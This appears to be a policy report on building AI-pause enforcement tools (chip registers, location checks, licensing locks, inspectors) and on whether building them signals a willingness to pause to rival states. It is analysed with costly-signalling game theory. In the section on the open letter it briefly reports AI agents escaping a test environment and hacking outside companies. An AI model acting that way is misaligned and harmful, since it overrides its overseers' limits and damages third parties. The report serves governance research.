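# Building the tools to enforce an AI pause before one is agreed, and what that tells a rival

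## Halt infrastructure and the case for building it before a pause

In AI policy, a pause means an agreed stop to the training or deployment of AI systems above some threshold. States have not agreed on one. Halt infrastructure would let them enforce a pause and check on each other while it lasted. It consists of an official register of AI chips, a way to confirm the chips' location, locks that can stop them working, and inspectors who visit the sites that house them. A government could build all of this years before any agreement. Several groups of researchers have urged governments to do so since 2025, and in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the United States to support work of this kind. Their case is about the ability to pause. Much less attention has gone to the separate question of whether a rival who sees a government building this infrastructure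 should conclude that the government is also willing to pause.

### Why the controls attach to chips

Building an AI model takes data, researchers' ideas and compute, which is the processing power used to train and run it. Compute is the easiest of these to detect. While a training method can be emailed across a border, AI chips are high-end processors that have to be made in a factory, shipped as freight and housed in data centres, where they draw a great deal of electricity.

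Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat compute as the main point where governments can intervene. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. They note that only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips. The other options they list are espionage, whistleblowers, surveillance of researchers' computers and tracking the movements of key scientists, which shows how awkward it is to police inputs other than compute.

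Compute also gives an agreement a measurable threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers a compute threshold to tests for dangerous abilities, because a test finds only the dangers its designers thought of. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Typical proposals would trigger scrutiny at 10^25 operations for one training run, or at a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

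Controlling AI chips can enforce a pause only as long as dangerous AI work needs a lot of them. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it regularly. Barnett and colleagues concede that if the compute requirement fell far enough, a pause might have to cover ordinary consumer computers as well.

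### What each part does in a pause

The *chip register* gives the authorities a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. *Location verification* confirms, by technical or physical means, that a chip is at its registered location. A *licensing lock* inside the chip stops or limits its work once its authorisation lapses. *Inspectors* go into data centres to count the chips and check what the owners are running on them.

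Suppose two states agree that nobody will train a model above a set size after 1 January. The register would show each side which sites are large enough to break the rule, and location checks would show whether chips had since moved from those sites to undeclared ones. When the authorisations on the big clusters came up for renewal, the licensing body would decline to renew them or would renew them for less computing work. Many chips would carry on serving existing models to customers, and inspectors would have to confirm that they were doing nothing else.

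If one part is missing, the others lose much of their value. Without location checks, a register relies on what owners report. Locks built into new chips do not cover existing ones, so inspectors have to check those by hand. Al Ramiah and colleagues make the same point about a slightly different set of parts (hardware controls, traceability and law), which they compare to the legs of a tripod. They argue that rules are ignored unless they are enforced, and that enforcement invites evasion if nobody checks compliance. The parts also differ in readiness, from shipment records that suppliers could hand over now to chip features that do not yet exist as working prototypes.

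### The argument from lead time

One reason to start early is that the tools take time to build. Barnett and colleagues reviewed five plans for restricting dangerous AI and found that all of them require substantial control over compute and most rely on at least some technology at a low stage of readiness. They conclude that governments must develop the infrastructure before they need it. According to MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of its governance research, building it may take years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on technical verification, which means checking how a counterparty uses its chips.

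The other reason to build early is that AI hardware gets harder to track as more of it is sold. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon for this reason, and they cite projections, made in 2025, that AI compute will grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If the first projection holds, about nine tenths of the compute in place at the end of the two years will have been added during them. A register opened at the start could record that compute at the point of sale, while one opened at the end would have to trace it through resellers, bankrupt cloud firms and other buyers.

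Delay makes a pause harder to enforce in two other ways. MIRI calls the chip supply chain "brittle" today, meaning that a few chokepoints give governments leverage over it, and warns that this leverage would weaken if the chain expanded first. MIRI researchers also write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, that monitoring becomes harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement takes effect. This is partly because stopping further training does not help much once somebody has trained a dangerous system. A pause then has to cover running existing models too, which involves far more chips and far more legitimate customers.

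Lead time also affects what kind of pause is possible. Barnett and colleagues describe a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders act only after serious harm. Good verification tools would let those leaders permit some workloads and forbid others, but without such tools the quick option is to switch chips off wholesale. IFP, which is more sceptical and does not argue for a slowdown now, similarly thinks that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably have to fall back on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

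AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could do much to verify a slowdown with simple methods. AI companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, so inspectors could have read-only access to those logs and to internal messages, and could question staff on site. This is a good objection to the strong version of the lead-time argument, which holds that no pause is possible until new hardware exists, but a much weaker objection to building a register. Inspectors can read the logs of a laboratory they know about, in a country that lets them in, but they need the register to find data centres that nobody has declared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, takes a position in between, concluding that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would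 need major investment in infrastructure first.

Barnett and colleagues consider a cruder option, a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rivals could check it easily because chip factories are large, costly and fragile. But it would do nothing about chips already in use, so even this plan, which needs the least enforcement machinery, depends on how soon it starts.

So the lead-time argument holds up best in a limited form. States could probably improvise a rough pause among willing and open parties, but they need tools built beforehand for a pause that takes effect quickly, lets ordinary AI use continue, and holds between governments that distrust each other.

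### Off Switch and Halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for a pause an "Off Switch". If the world used it, the result would be a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI. The Halt could last decades, until the field has justified confidence that it can go on safely. In this report's terms, a Halt is a long, worldwide pause, and an Off Switch is halt infrastructure together with the laws and institutions that operate it.

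Barnett and Scher separate building the capacity to halt from halting because they see too little political consensus for a Halt at present. Their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They write that building the capacity does not entail shutting anything down immediately or require agreement about how large the risks are. A government that worries mainly about terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities could want the same monitoring. MIRI's Malo Bourgon made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that an off-switch would not mean the end of all AI development (transcript on openparliament.ca).

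The distinction is sound, but Barnett and Scher, who draw it, openly favour a path on which the Off Switch leads into a Halt. A reader in a foreign ministry could fairly ask whether the builders would also want a Halt or would only want the switch.

The paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, is closer to an engineering brief. Several contributors worked independently, and one came from the campaign group PauseAI. The paper takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI work and groups them by where they act. Hardware mechanisms would cap the number of operations a chip can perform, make the chip depend on a licence, or limit how many chips can work together. Supply-chain mechanisms would include a global registry, a documented chain of custody and identity checks on buyers. Legal mechanisms consist of export and production controls. For each, the paper covers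 who sets the rule, what enforces it and how outsiders would confirm compliance. It explicitly does not assume that the political will exists. It aims to establish what a pause would require, because its contributors think there may be only a few years left to build the necessary infrastructure.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), brought the idea to a much larger public on 28 July 2026. It had 1,171 signatories in an early count and over 1,300 by the time IFP wrote about it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

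According to the letter, AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could push progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The signatories argue that society may then need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is no means of slowing everyone together. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools ..." automated AI development. They do not specify a chip register or lock, or ask anyone to slow down now.

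Many people read the request for tools to enforce a slowdown as a call for one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) accurately reported that the signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but a CNN story the same day was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). An intelligence analyst in Beijing could make the same mistake as CNN, or could suspect a trick and wrongly dismiss the request as insincere.

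The signatories also had different intentions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their remarks in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world must coordinate to slow the race. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, and signed because he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee signed but said he was "not in favor of stopping". All three signed the same request, so an observer cannot tell from it which of them is typical.

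### Being able to pause and being willing to

The lead-time argument gives reasonably good support to the claim that building early makes a pause possible, or at least faster and less crude. It does not support the further claim that building early shows a rival that the builder would pause. That claim needs different evidence, because a government could build the same register and locks whether or not it intended to pause.

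A government that builds halt infrastructure may be a *sincere builder*, which would pause if its rival did, or an *insincere builder*, which wants its rival to pause while it carries on. Both open registers, fund research on locks and train inspectors. The insincere builder may even be more eager to do so, since an inspection agreement would put its people inside the rival's data centres. Barnett and Scher themselves observe that many measures useful for an Off Switch would also help a US national project to race for superintelligence, and vice versa. A developer can also be willing to pause when no enforcement tools exist. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic chose to delay the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, with no licensing lock to enforce the delay.

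Few proposals for halt infrastructure, if any, make the second claim. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis and Al Ramiah and colleagues all argue from feasibility. The letter does not mention signalling to rivals. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter for spreading common knowledge that coordination might be needed, but he was talking about the statement, not the tools.

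Most writers who discuss signals focus on something other than a pause. A costly signal is an action that others believe because a state with different intentions would lose too much by taking it. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommend such signals for AI policy in general in *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage asks how a developer could show that its work is harmless and finds this inherently difficult. The nearest match is *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which applies the theory to a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. It explicitly sets aside the option a pause concerns, which is not building superintelligence in the first place.

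Once an agreement is in place, working verification could make a rival's intentions matter much less. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it would let both countries pace their AI development without naively trusting each other. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly contrasts unproven goodwill with mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Before an agreement, however, a government still has to decide whether negotiating is worth the trouble, and it must judge that mostly by the rival's conduct.

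IFP advises governments to take preparatory steps that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. This is sensible for an official unsure about those risks, but it may not convince a rival that a state is willing to pause. A state with no thought of pausing would take much the same steps anyway, and a rival can work that out. The rival could also interpret location checks on chips as a measure against smuggling, which is the target of American legislation such as the Chip Security Act.

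Three questions remain for anyone deciding what to build or judging a rival who has already built it. Does building halt infrastructure before an agreement reveal an intention to pause? How much does it cost, and how much of that could the builder not recover? Do the tools' other uses undermine any signal that building them would otherwise send?

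## When a costly step tells a rival something

Sincere and insincere builders can both promise to pause without giving anything up, so a rival learns little from the promise. The rival learns more from a step that one kind of government would take and the other would refuse. If only the sincere builder takes the step, the two kinds *separate*, and the rival can infer the builder's intentions from its actions.

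A costly step does not necessarily tell a rival anything. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Employers cannot see an applicant's ability directly, but if less able people find studying harder, employers can use degrees to sort applicants even if their courses taught them nothing useful. If everybody gets a degree, employers learn nothing from it, however much it cost.

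### Sinking costs and tying hands

Most work on costly signals in international relations starts from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), which distinguishes two ways for leaders to make others believe them. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, and the money is gone even if the crisis ends peacefully. A leader can also tie hands by arranging to suffer later for failing to follow through. The usual example is a president's public vow to defend an ally. The president would lose support at home by abandoning the ally, but loses nothing if nobody attacks it.

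A sunk cost can separate governments that would fight from those that would not. Suppose two countries claim the same province, and one will give way if it believes the other would fight. The province is worth 20 to a government that would fight for it and 5 to one that would not. Mobilising costs 8. A government that would fight gains 12 by mobilising. The other kind would lose 3, so it does not mobilise. Any cost above 5 and up to 20 would separate them in the same way.

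In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending either type of signal and then failing to act. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tied hands make war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real crisis.

In the province example, spending makes a threat credible because a government that means its threat values the province more than a bluffer does, so it will spend more. Spending does not reliably make a promise of restraint credible, because the government least inclined to keep the promise may gain the most from being believed.

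### Costs that come later and costs that come back

Quek noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ in both timing and conditions. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterwards, while tied hands impose a cost later, and only if the state breaks its word. Timing and conditions can combine in four ways, and Fearon had named two of them.

| | State pays whatever it does | Cost depends on what the state does |
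|---|---|---|
| State pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| State pays later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

An *installment cost* is one that the state will have to pay in future whatever happens. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where building the base is a sunk cost and guarding and staffing it are installment costs. The running costs can easily exceed the building costs. Quek puts the special infrastructure for nuclear weapons at existing local airbases at $384 million in total, and the upkeep of a single NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year.

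A rival has reason to give installments less weight than money already spent, because some of the payments are years away and the state might stop making them. Quek points out that a few installments are almost impossible to escape, for instance when dismantling an installation would cost more than running it. Others depend on a future government's goodwill, so the state needs some way to commit itself to paying before even the spending plan is believable.

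With a *reducible cost*, the state pays now and recovers some of the value if it does what it signalled. Quek's example is a bomb shelter for civilians. Shelters do little to help an army win, but they reduce the harm a war does to the country that built them. A government that never intends to fight gets no such return. Quek quotes the American air force general Carl Spaatz, who thought that Soviet shelter-building could be one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions.

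Quek identifies three ways for a state to recover such a cost. It may have paid early for part of what a war would require anyway, as when it buys weapons. Early preparation may also be cheaper than the same preparation in a hurry. Finally, a government that lost popularity by raising taxes for defence can benefit politically by claiming foresight once war comes.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is weak evidence that such steps matter to a rival. Nikita Khrushchev received a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties just before he wrote to propose a settlement. But at about the same time he also learned that American forces had gone on higher alert and that a journalist believed an attack was close. The hospital report may have contributed to his decision, but nobody can say how much.

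### What Quek's experiment found

Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and one size, either 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly.

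The descriptions were deliberately bare. In the sunk-cost version, X had paid and could not recover the money. In the tied-hands version, X would pay only if it failed to carry out the threat. In the installment version, X would pay over time whether or not it carried out the threat. In the reducible version, X had already paid, and would get all of the money back if it carried out the threat and none otherwise. People rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

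| Kind of cost | Average rating, cost 0 | Average rating, cost 2 | Average rating, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than a costless threat. The gain from high installment costs was small enough to be chance, which fits the idea that people discount future payments. Small costs of these three types made no reliable difference, but a small reducible cost raised the average rating by almost a full point and a large one by nearly two.

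One explanation for why a small cost does nothing is that a half-hearted signal shows that the state is unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. This idea goes back to a conjecture of Fearon's. If it carries over to AI, a government gains little by opening a voluntary register that covers a handful of sites.

At a cost of 0, all four versions describe the same threat, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is bigger than the effect of a high cost in every version except the reducible one, so the wording of the questions must have mattered a good deal. Changes along a row are therefore more informative than comparisons between rows.

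Respondents also knew exactly what X had paid and what it would get back, whereas a rival's analysts would have to estimate both. The respondents were ordinary Americans rather than intelligence analysts, a concern Quek partly answers by citing research in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. But the experiment tested a threat to fight rather than a reassurance, and Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder to signal than resolve. At most, then, Quek's results suggest that observers find a step more convincing when they can see that the state recovers its money by keeping its word.

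### Sorting the parts of halt infrastructure

CSET applied the same four kinds of cost to AI policy in the full version of *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It lists public commitments to test AI models and votes in multilateral bodies as ways for governments to tie their hands. It counts licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms and heavy investment in test facilities as sunk costs. Accounting tools for AI chips in data centres and techniques for sustained verification are installment costs. Reducible costs include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

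The labels are a reasonable guide to the main cost of each measure, but they are less helpful for judging halt infrastructure, because nearly every part of it mixes several kinds of cost. A register of algorithms and a record of chips both have to be set up and kept current, yet CSET lists one as a sunk cost and the other as an installment cost. None of CSET's three case studies concerns a pause, so the question of how much of the spending a pause would repay does not arise.

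The table below therefore splits each part into components. The classification is this report's own.

| Part | State pays now | State pays every year | What a pause gives back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Legislation, database, first count of chips | Updates and audits | No emergency search for chips |
| Location verification | Development and testing | Running checks, following up failures | Fewer chips to trace or to switch off wholesale |
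| Licensing lock | Design, changes to chip production | Issuing authorisations, protecting the system from attack | A way to limit large training runs while other work continues |
| Inspectors | Recruitment, training, equipment | Salaries and visits | A trained service on the first day |

The last column shows why the spending is only partly a sunk cost. Fearon, whom Quek quotes, defines sunk costs as those that "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing". Like the bomb shelters, halt infrastructure does affect the relative value of the builder's options, because pausing is cheaper for a state that already has it.

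All three of Quek's routes apply. A state that agrees to a pause would have to pay for a register and inspectors anyway, so building them early pays part of that cost in advance. Building early can also lower the total cost, because chips are harder to trace once they have been resold. A minister whom opponents mocked for training inspectors with nothing to inspect would look better once the inspectors were needed.

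The comparison with shelters has limits. A government can go to war on its own, but a pause needs the rival's agreement, so if talks fail, a government that built enforcement tools can't recoup their cost through a pause. Shelters also have few uses in peacetime, while a chip register has several, such as enforcing export controls, and these can justify its cost even without a pause.

Nothing in the table commits the builder to a pause. A government with a full register, working locks and a trained inspectorate can still refuse to pause without penalty. It could create a penalty by publicly pledging to pause if its rival does. Patell and Guest suggest that money already spent might strengthen such a pledge, because voters may resent the waste more than they would the broken promise alone.

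Patell and Guest also describe a much stronger measure. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest class this as a reducible cost, since the United States keeps the benefit of the chips as long as it keeps its word. They acknowledge that such mechanisms are far outside current national security policy. A lock that the builder controls alone has no such outside check. The builder can keep renewing its own authorisations, and a rival can see that.

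### A game in which no sunk cost works

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's game to a state that is about to gain overwhelming power from AI. They call this power a decisive strategic advantage, shortened here to *dominance*. State A is either restrained, meaning it does not want to use dominance against State B, or aggressive, meaning it does. State B does not know which. State A first chooses how much to spend on a signal. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, State A gains dominance and chooses whether to use it.

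The model uses symbols, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose State A loses 10 in a war, and dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive State A and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that State B attacks unless it sees the signal. A restrained State A then loses 10 if it doesn't send the signal, and only what the signal takes to send if it does. It will therefore accept a loss of up to 10 to send it.

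An aggressive state also loses 10 without the signal. If it sends the signal, it avoids the war and goes on to gain 50, so it would give up as much as 60 to do so. If sending the signal means giving up 8, both kinds of state send it. At 30 only the aggressive state would, which is the reverse of what State B needs, and at 70 neither would. There is no level at which the restrained state would send the signal and the aggressive one would not.

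Patell and Guest prove the general result in their Appendix C by assuming that a separating price exists and deriving a contradiction. If the price is below the value of dominance plus the cost of war (60 here), the aggressive state copies the signal. If the price is above that sum, it also exceeds the cost of war alone, so the restrained state prefers war to sending the signal. The example's limits of 10 and 60 follow from their payoffs. The result still holds if an aggressive state suffers a loss for leaving its dominance unused, and it also applies to installment costs.

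Tied hands work differently because a restrained state never incurs the penalty. If the penalty for using dominance is at least 50, even an aggressive state leaves its dominance unused. State B is then safe with both kinds of state, although it still cannot tell them apart. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit their own country. A dominant state would also have less to fear from other governments. In their game, tied hands let State B tell the two kinds apart only if an aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold dominance without using it.

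They identify two further problems for any signal of restraint. The *power shift problem* is that a state's incentives may change greatly once AI has made it more powerful. A sum that would be painful for a country to forfeit today may be trivial once its economy has grown enormously. Yoder makes the related argument that rising powers in general may cooperate while they are weak because others constrain them, so their cooperation gives little evidence of how they will act when they are strong.

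The *type shift problem* is that a sincere government may change its mind or be replaced by an aggressive one. Patell and Guest's rule is that State B should hold back from war only if the probability of such a change is no greater than its losses from war divided by the losses it would suffer if State A used its dominance. If those losses are 10 and 40, State B can tolerate a 25% chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. Elections alone might account for much of that 25%.

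Patell and Guest model a state that is on its way to dominance and promises not to use it, whereas a pause would stop either side from acquiring dominance. An insincere builder that fools its rival cannot simply collect the payoff of 50, because an agreed pause would put inspectors in its own data centres too. It might still gain a hidden lead, or a few months in which the rival slows down and it does not.

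This shrinks the aggressive state's advantage, but the step still does not show a rival which kind of state it faces. If dominance were worth nothing to either state in the game above, each would pay up to 10 to avoid a war, so there would be no price that only one of them would pay. A step can separate the two only if something makes it worth more to the sincere builder than to the insincere one. With halt infrastructure, the obvious candidate is the money that a pause gives back.

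### A test for building early

The test in this part is this report's own. No published model stands behind it, and the numbers are invented to show how it behaves. It has four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of building the infrastructure.
- *B* is what a government gains if the rival believes it would pause.
- *R* is the repurposing value, meaning what the infrastructure is worth to its builder if no pause ever comes.
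- *H* is the sincere builder's expected saving when a pause comes.

An insincere builder does not mean to pause, so *H* is zero for it. Each government builds if its total benefit at least covers the cost. The two kinds separate when the cost is too high for the insincere builder and still acceptable to the sincere one:

B(insincere) + R(insincere) < C ≤ B(sincere) + R(sincere) + H

Let *B* be 8 for the insincere builder and 6 for the sincere one. The insincere builder gains more from the rival's trust because it hopes to keep working while the rival stops. Let *R* be 1 for both, and let *H* be 5 for the sincere builder only. The benefits then total 9 for the insincere builder and 12 for the sincere one. If the infrastructure costs 10, only the sincere one builds it.

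Now suppose that the insincere government finds more uses for the tools, so that its repurposing value rises.

| R(insincere) | Insincere builder's total | Sincere builder's total | Costs that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | Above 9, up to 12 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | Above 11, up to 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | None |

When the repurposing value is 3, a cost of 10 no longer separates the sincere government from the insincere one, because both build. The rival learns something only if the cost is above 11 and no higher than 12. Once the repurposing value reaches 4, no cost works. At 5, for example, raising the cost would deter the sincere government before the insincere one.

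Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into making AI models follow a written specification. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so paying for it may be weak evidence of restraint unless a public declaration goes with it. Their sunk-cost game is also a special case of the test. Convincing the rival is worth 60 to the aggressive state and 10 to the restrained one, and the other benefits are zero. No cost can therefore distinguish the two states, because it would have to be above 60 to deter the aggressive state and no more than 10 for the restrained state to accept it.

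Rearranging the inequality shows that a workable cost exists only when the saving *H* is larger than the insincere builder's combined advantage in *B* and *R*. In the starting example that advantage is 2 and the saving is 5, which leaves a comfortable range of workable costs. An official who wants to send a clearer signal can try to increase the saving, choose tools with fewer other uses, or accept inspections that would make it harder to cheat during a pause. Adding expense for its own sake helps only within that range, and may deter the sincere government that the signal should identify.

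The saving is an expected value, so it depends on how likely the sincere builder thinks a pause is. If early building would save 10 in a pause and the chance of one is 50%, *H* is 5. If the chance drops to 20%, *H* is 2 and no cost separates the two kinds, even with a repurposing value of 1 on both sides. This is a problem for the case for building early, because when a pause looks unlikely, a government that expects to use the tools in a pause is hard to tell apart from one that builds them for other reasons.

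The insincere builder's gain can also grow. If AI advances during the years between the start of building and the start of talks, and the advantage from a rival's slowdown rises from 8 to 11, the range closes, as it would with a larger repurposing value. The power shift problem therefore applies to a pause too. A pause that took effect could prevent dominance, but the builder has to convince its rival beforehand, while the insincere builder's gain is still growing.

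The test also assumes that both governments build the same thing at the same cost. An insincere builder might put up a cheap imitation, with a register that misses half the data centres or inspectors with no power to enter them. If the imitation costs 6 and the rival cannot tell the difference, the relevant cost for the insincere builder is 6, not 10. The signal therefore needs details that outsiders can check, but governments have reasons to keep some of those details private. CSET warns of this tension between transparency for signalling and concerns about privacy and security.

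An analyst cannot observe how much a foreign government values its rival's trust, and the government may not know either, so the result of putting estimates into the inequality should not be treated as a measurement. The test is better at showing which fact matters most in a particular case. If the infrastructure would be worth building even without a pause, for example, an insincere government would build it too, and the analyst needs no further estimates.

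### Partial evidence

Building the tools rarely separates sincere governments from insincere ones perfectly. More commonly, both kinds build, but sincere governments do so more often. A rival that sees a government build can still learn from this, using Bayes' rule to calculate how much more likely it is that the government is sincere.

Suppose a rival's analysts think there is a 30% chance that a government is sincere before it builds anything, and that 90% of sincere governments would build the tools, as would 60% of insincere ones. Out of 100 such governments, 30 are sincere and 27 of those build. The other 70 are insincere and 42 of those build. Since 27 of the 69 governments that build are sincere, analysts who see a government build should raise their estimate from 30% to 39%.

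The same step is much stronger evidence if only 10% of insincere governments would build. Then 27 sincere governments and 7 insincere ones build, and the estimated chance that the builder is sincere rises to 79%. An analyst therefore needs to know how often insincere governments would build, as well as how often sincere ones would. The result also depends on the starting estimate of 30%, which will vary among analysts with different views of the builder.

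Not building is also evidence. In the case where 60% of insincere governments build, 3 sincere and 28 insincere governments do not, so a government that has built nothing has about a 10% chance of being sincere. An official who thinks the signal from a register is too weak to bother with should consider that building one may earn the government only modest trust, but not building one loses it a good deal more.

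Whether a modest gain in the rival's confidence is enough depends on what the rival has to decide. Suppose the rival would gain 6 from opening talks if the builder is sincere and lose 4 if the builder is not. Talks break even at a 40% chance of sincerity, so a rival whose estimate is 39% would need only a little more evidence to open them. Patell and Guest similarly argue that when a rival is unsure about a state's capabilities and intentions, a slight rise in the rival's confidence might be enough to keep it from launching a preventive war.

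They also suggest that a government could combine several measures that are each too weak alone, which works if the measures give independent evidence. In the example, a sincere government is one and a half times as likely to build as an insincere one. If each of the four parts of halt infrastructure gave independent evidence of that strength, an analyst who saw all four would raise their estimate of the probability that the government is sincere from 30% to about 68%.

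The parts are unlikely to be independent, though. A government that wants a register to catch chip smugglers probably wants location checks, and perhaps inspectors, for the same reason. Once the analyst allows for a smuggling motive, the location checks add very little evidence, and the estimate should stay much closer to 39% than to 68%. A part that a smuggling campaign would not need, such as a lock that the builder cannot renew without its rival's consent, would shift the estimate further.

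## Registering AI chips and tracking where they are

A government can start a chip register from the same sales records whether it wants to catch smugglers or prepare for a pause. Export controls concern chips that go abroad, but a pause would also have to cover chips in the government's own country, which are the ones a rival would worry about. An American register that left out American data centres might stop some smuggling, but Beijing could not use it to check whether American companies had stopped training.

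### Choosing which chips count

The register needs a legal definition of an AI chip, and American export law already contains one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would apply to high-performance chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090. These classes depend mainly on a chip's performance, not its maker, so another country could apply the same definition to Huawei's chips.

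A simpler approach is to list the main products. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the dedicated AI chips of the largest designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out gaming graphics cards, although some AI developers use them. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that in October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia processors on Chinese network addresses, of which 1,156 were RTX 4090 gaming cards. Registering every gamer's card would make little sense, but a government could require registration from anyone who installs such cards in large numbers.

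Officials also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million processors of its Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI explains that he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each processor separately, so the number of processors was 3 million. If a maker reported pieces of silicon and the owners declared processors, half the chips would seem to be missing.

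Newer chips do several times the work of older ones, so a register should total the chips' speed as well as count them. Epoch AI measures chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3. An H100 can do roughly 2 × 10^15 of these operations per second, so the cluster threshold of 10^20 that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention corresponds to about 50,000 H100s. Losing track of a few hundred chips would therefore make little difference to a pause, but losing track of 50,000 in one building would break it.

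Each entry should contain the chip's model, owner, site, status (in storage, running or scrapped) and the serial number on its label. Because anyone can print a label, the entry should also contain the cryptographic identity inside the chip, which the chip can use to prove which one it is.

### Collecting the sales records

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or to distributors, who pass them on to resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors but describe a scattered network of small resellers. Records of who has the chips are therefore best close to the factory, and a government should begin by requiring each maker to report the identity and first buyer of every chip it has shipped.

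Some companies design chips for their own use, so there is no ordinary sale to record. Google was the only direct customer for its own AI chips until 2026. It buys them from Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders, so the register would need records from Broadcom and the factory.

Officials can then match invoices against shipping documents, export filings and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this reading. They warn that smugglers can forge documents, and expect these checks to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication.

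American exporters already report chip quantities and end users to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. These reports cover past shipments, so they do not show what a site holds today. Some foreign data-centre operators with special approval to receive controlled chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A government could extend these requirements to every large owner of AI chips, at home and abroad.

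Outside estimates can't replace chipmakers' own records, even for Nvidia, the best-documented company. Epoch AI used Nvidia's revenue and typical chip prices to estimate that the company had shipped 4.3 million chips of its older Hopper generation and 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures of 4 million and 3 million. The totals nearly agree, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15% lower than Huang's figure, and Epoch AI is less sure of its estimates for other makers.

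### Recovering the chips already sold

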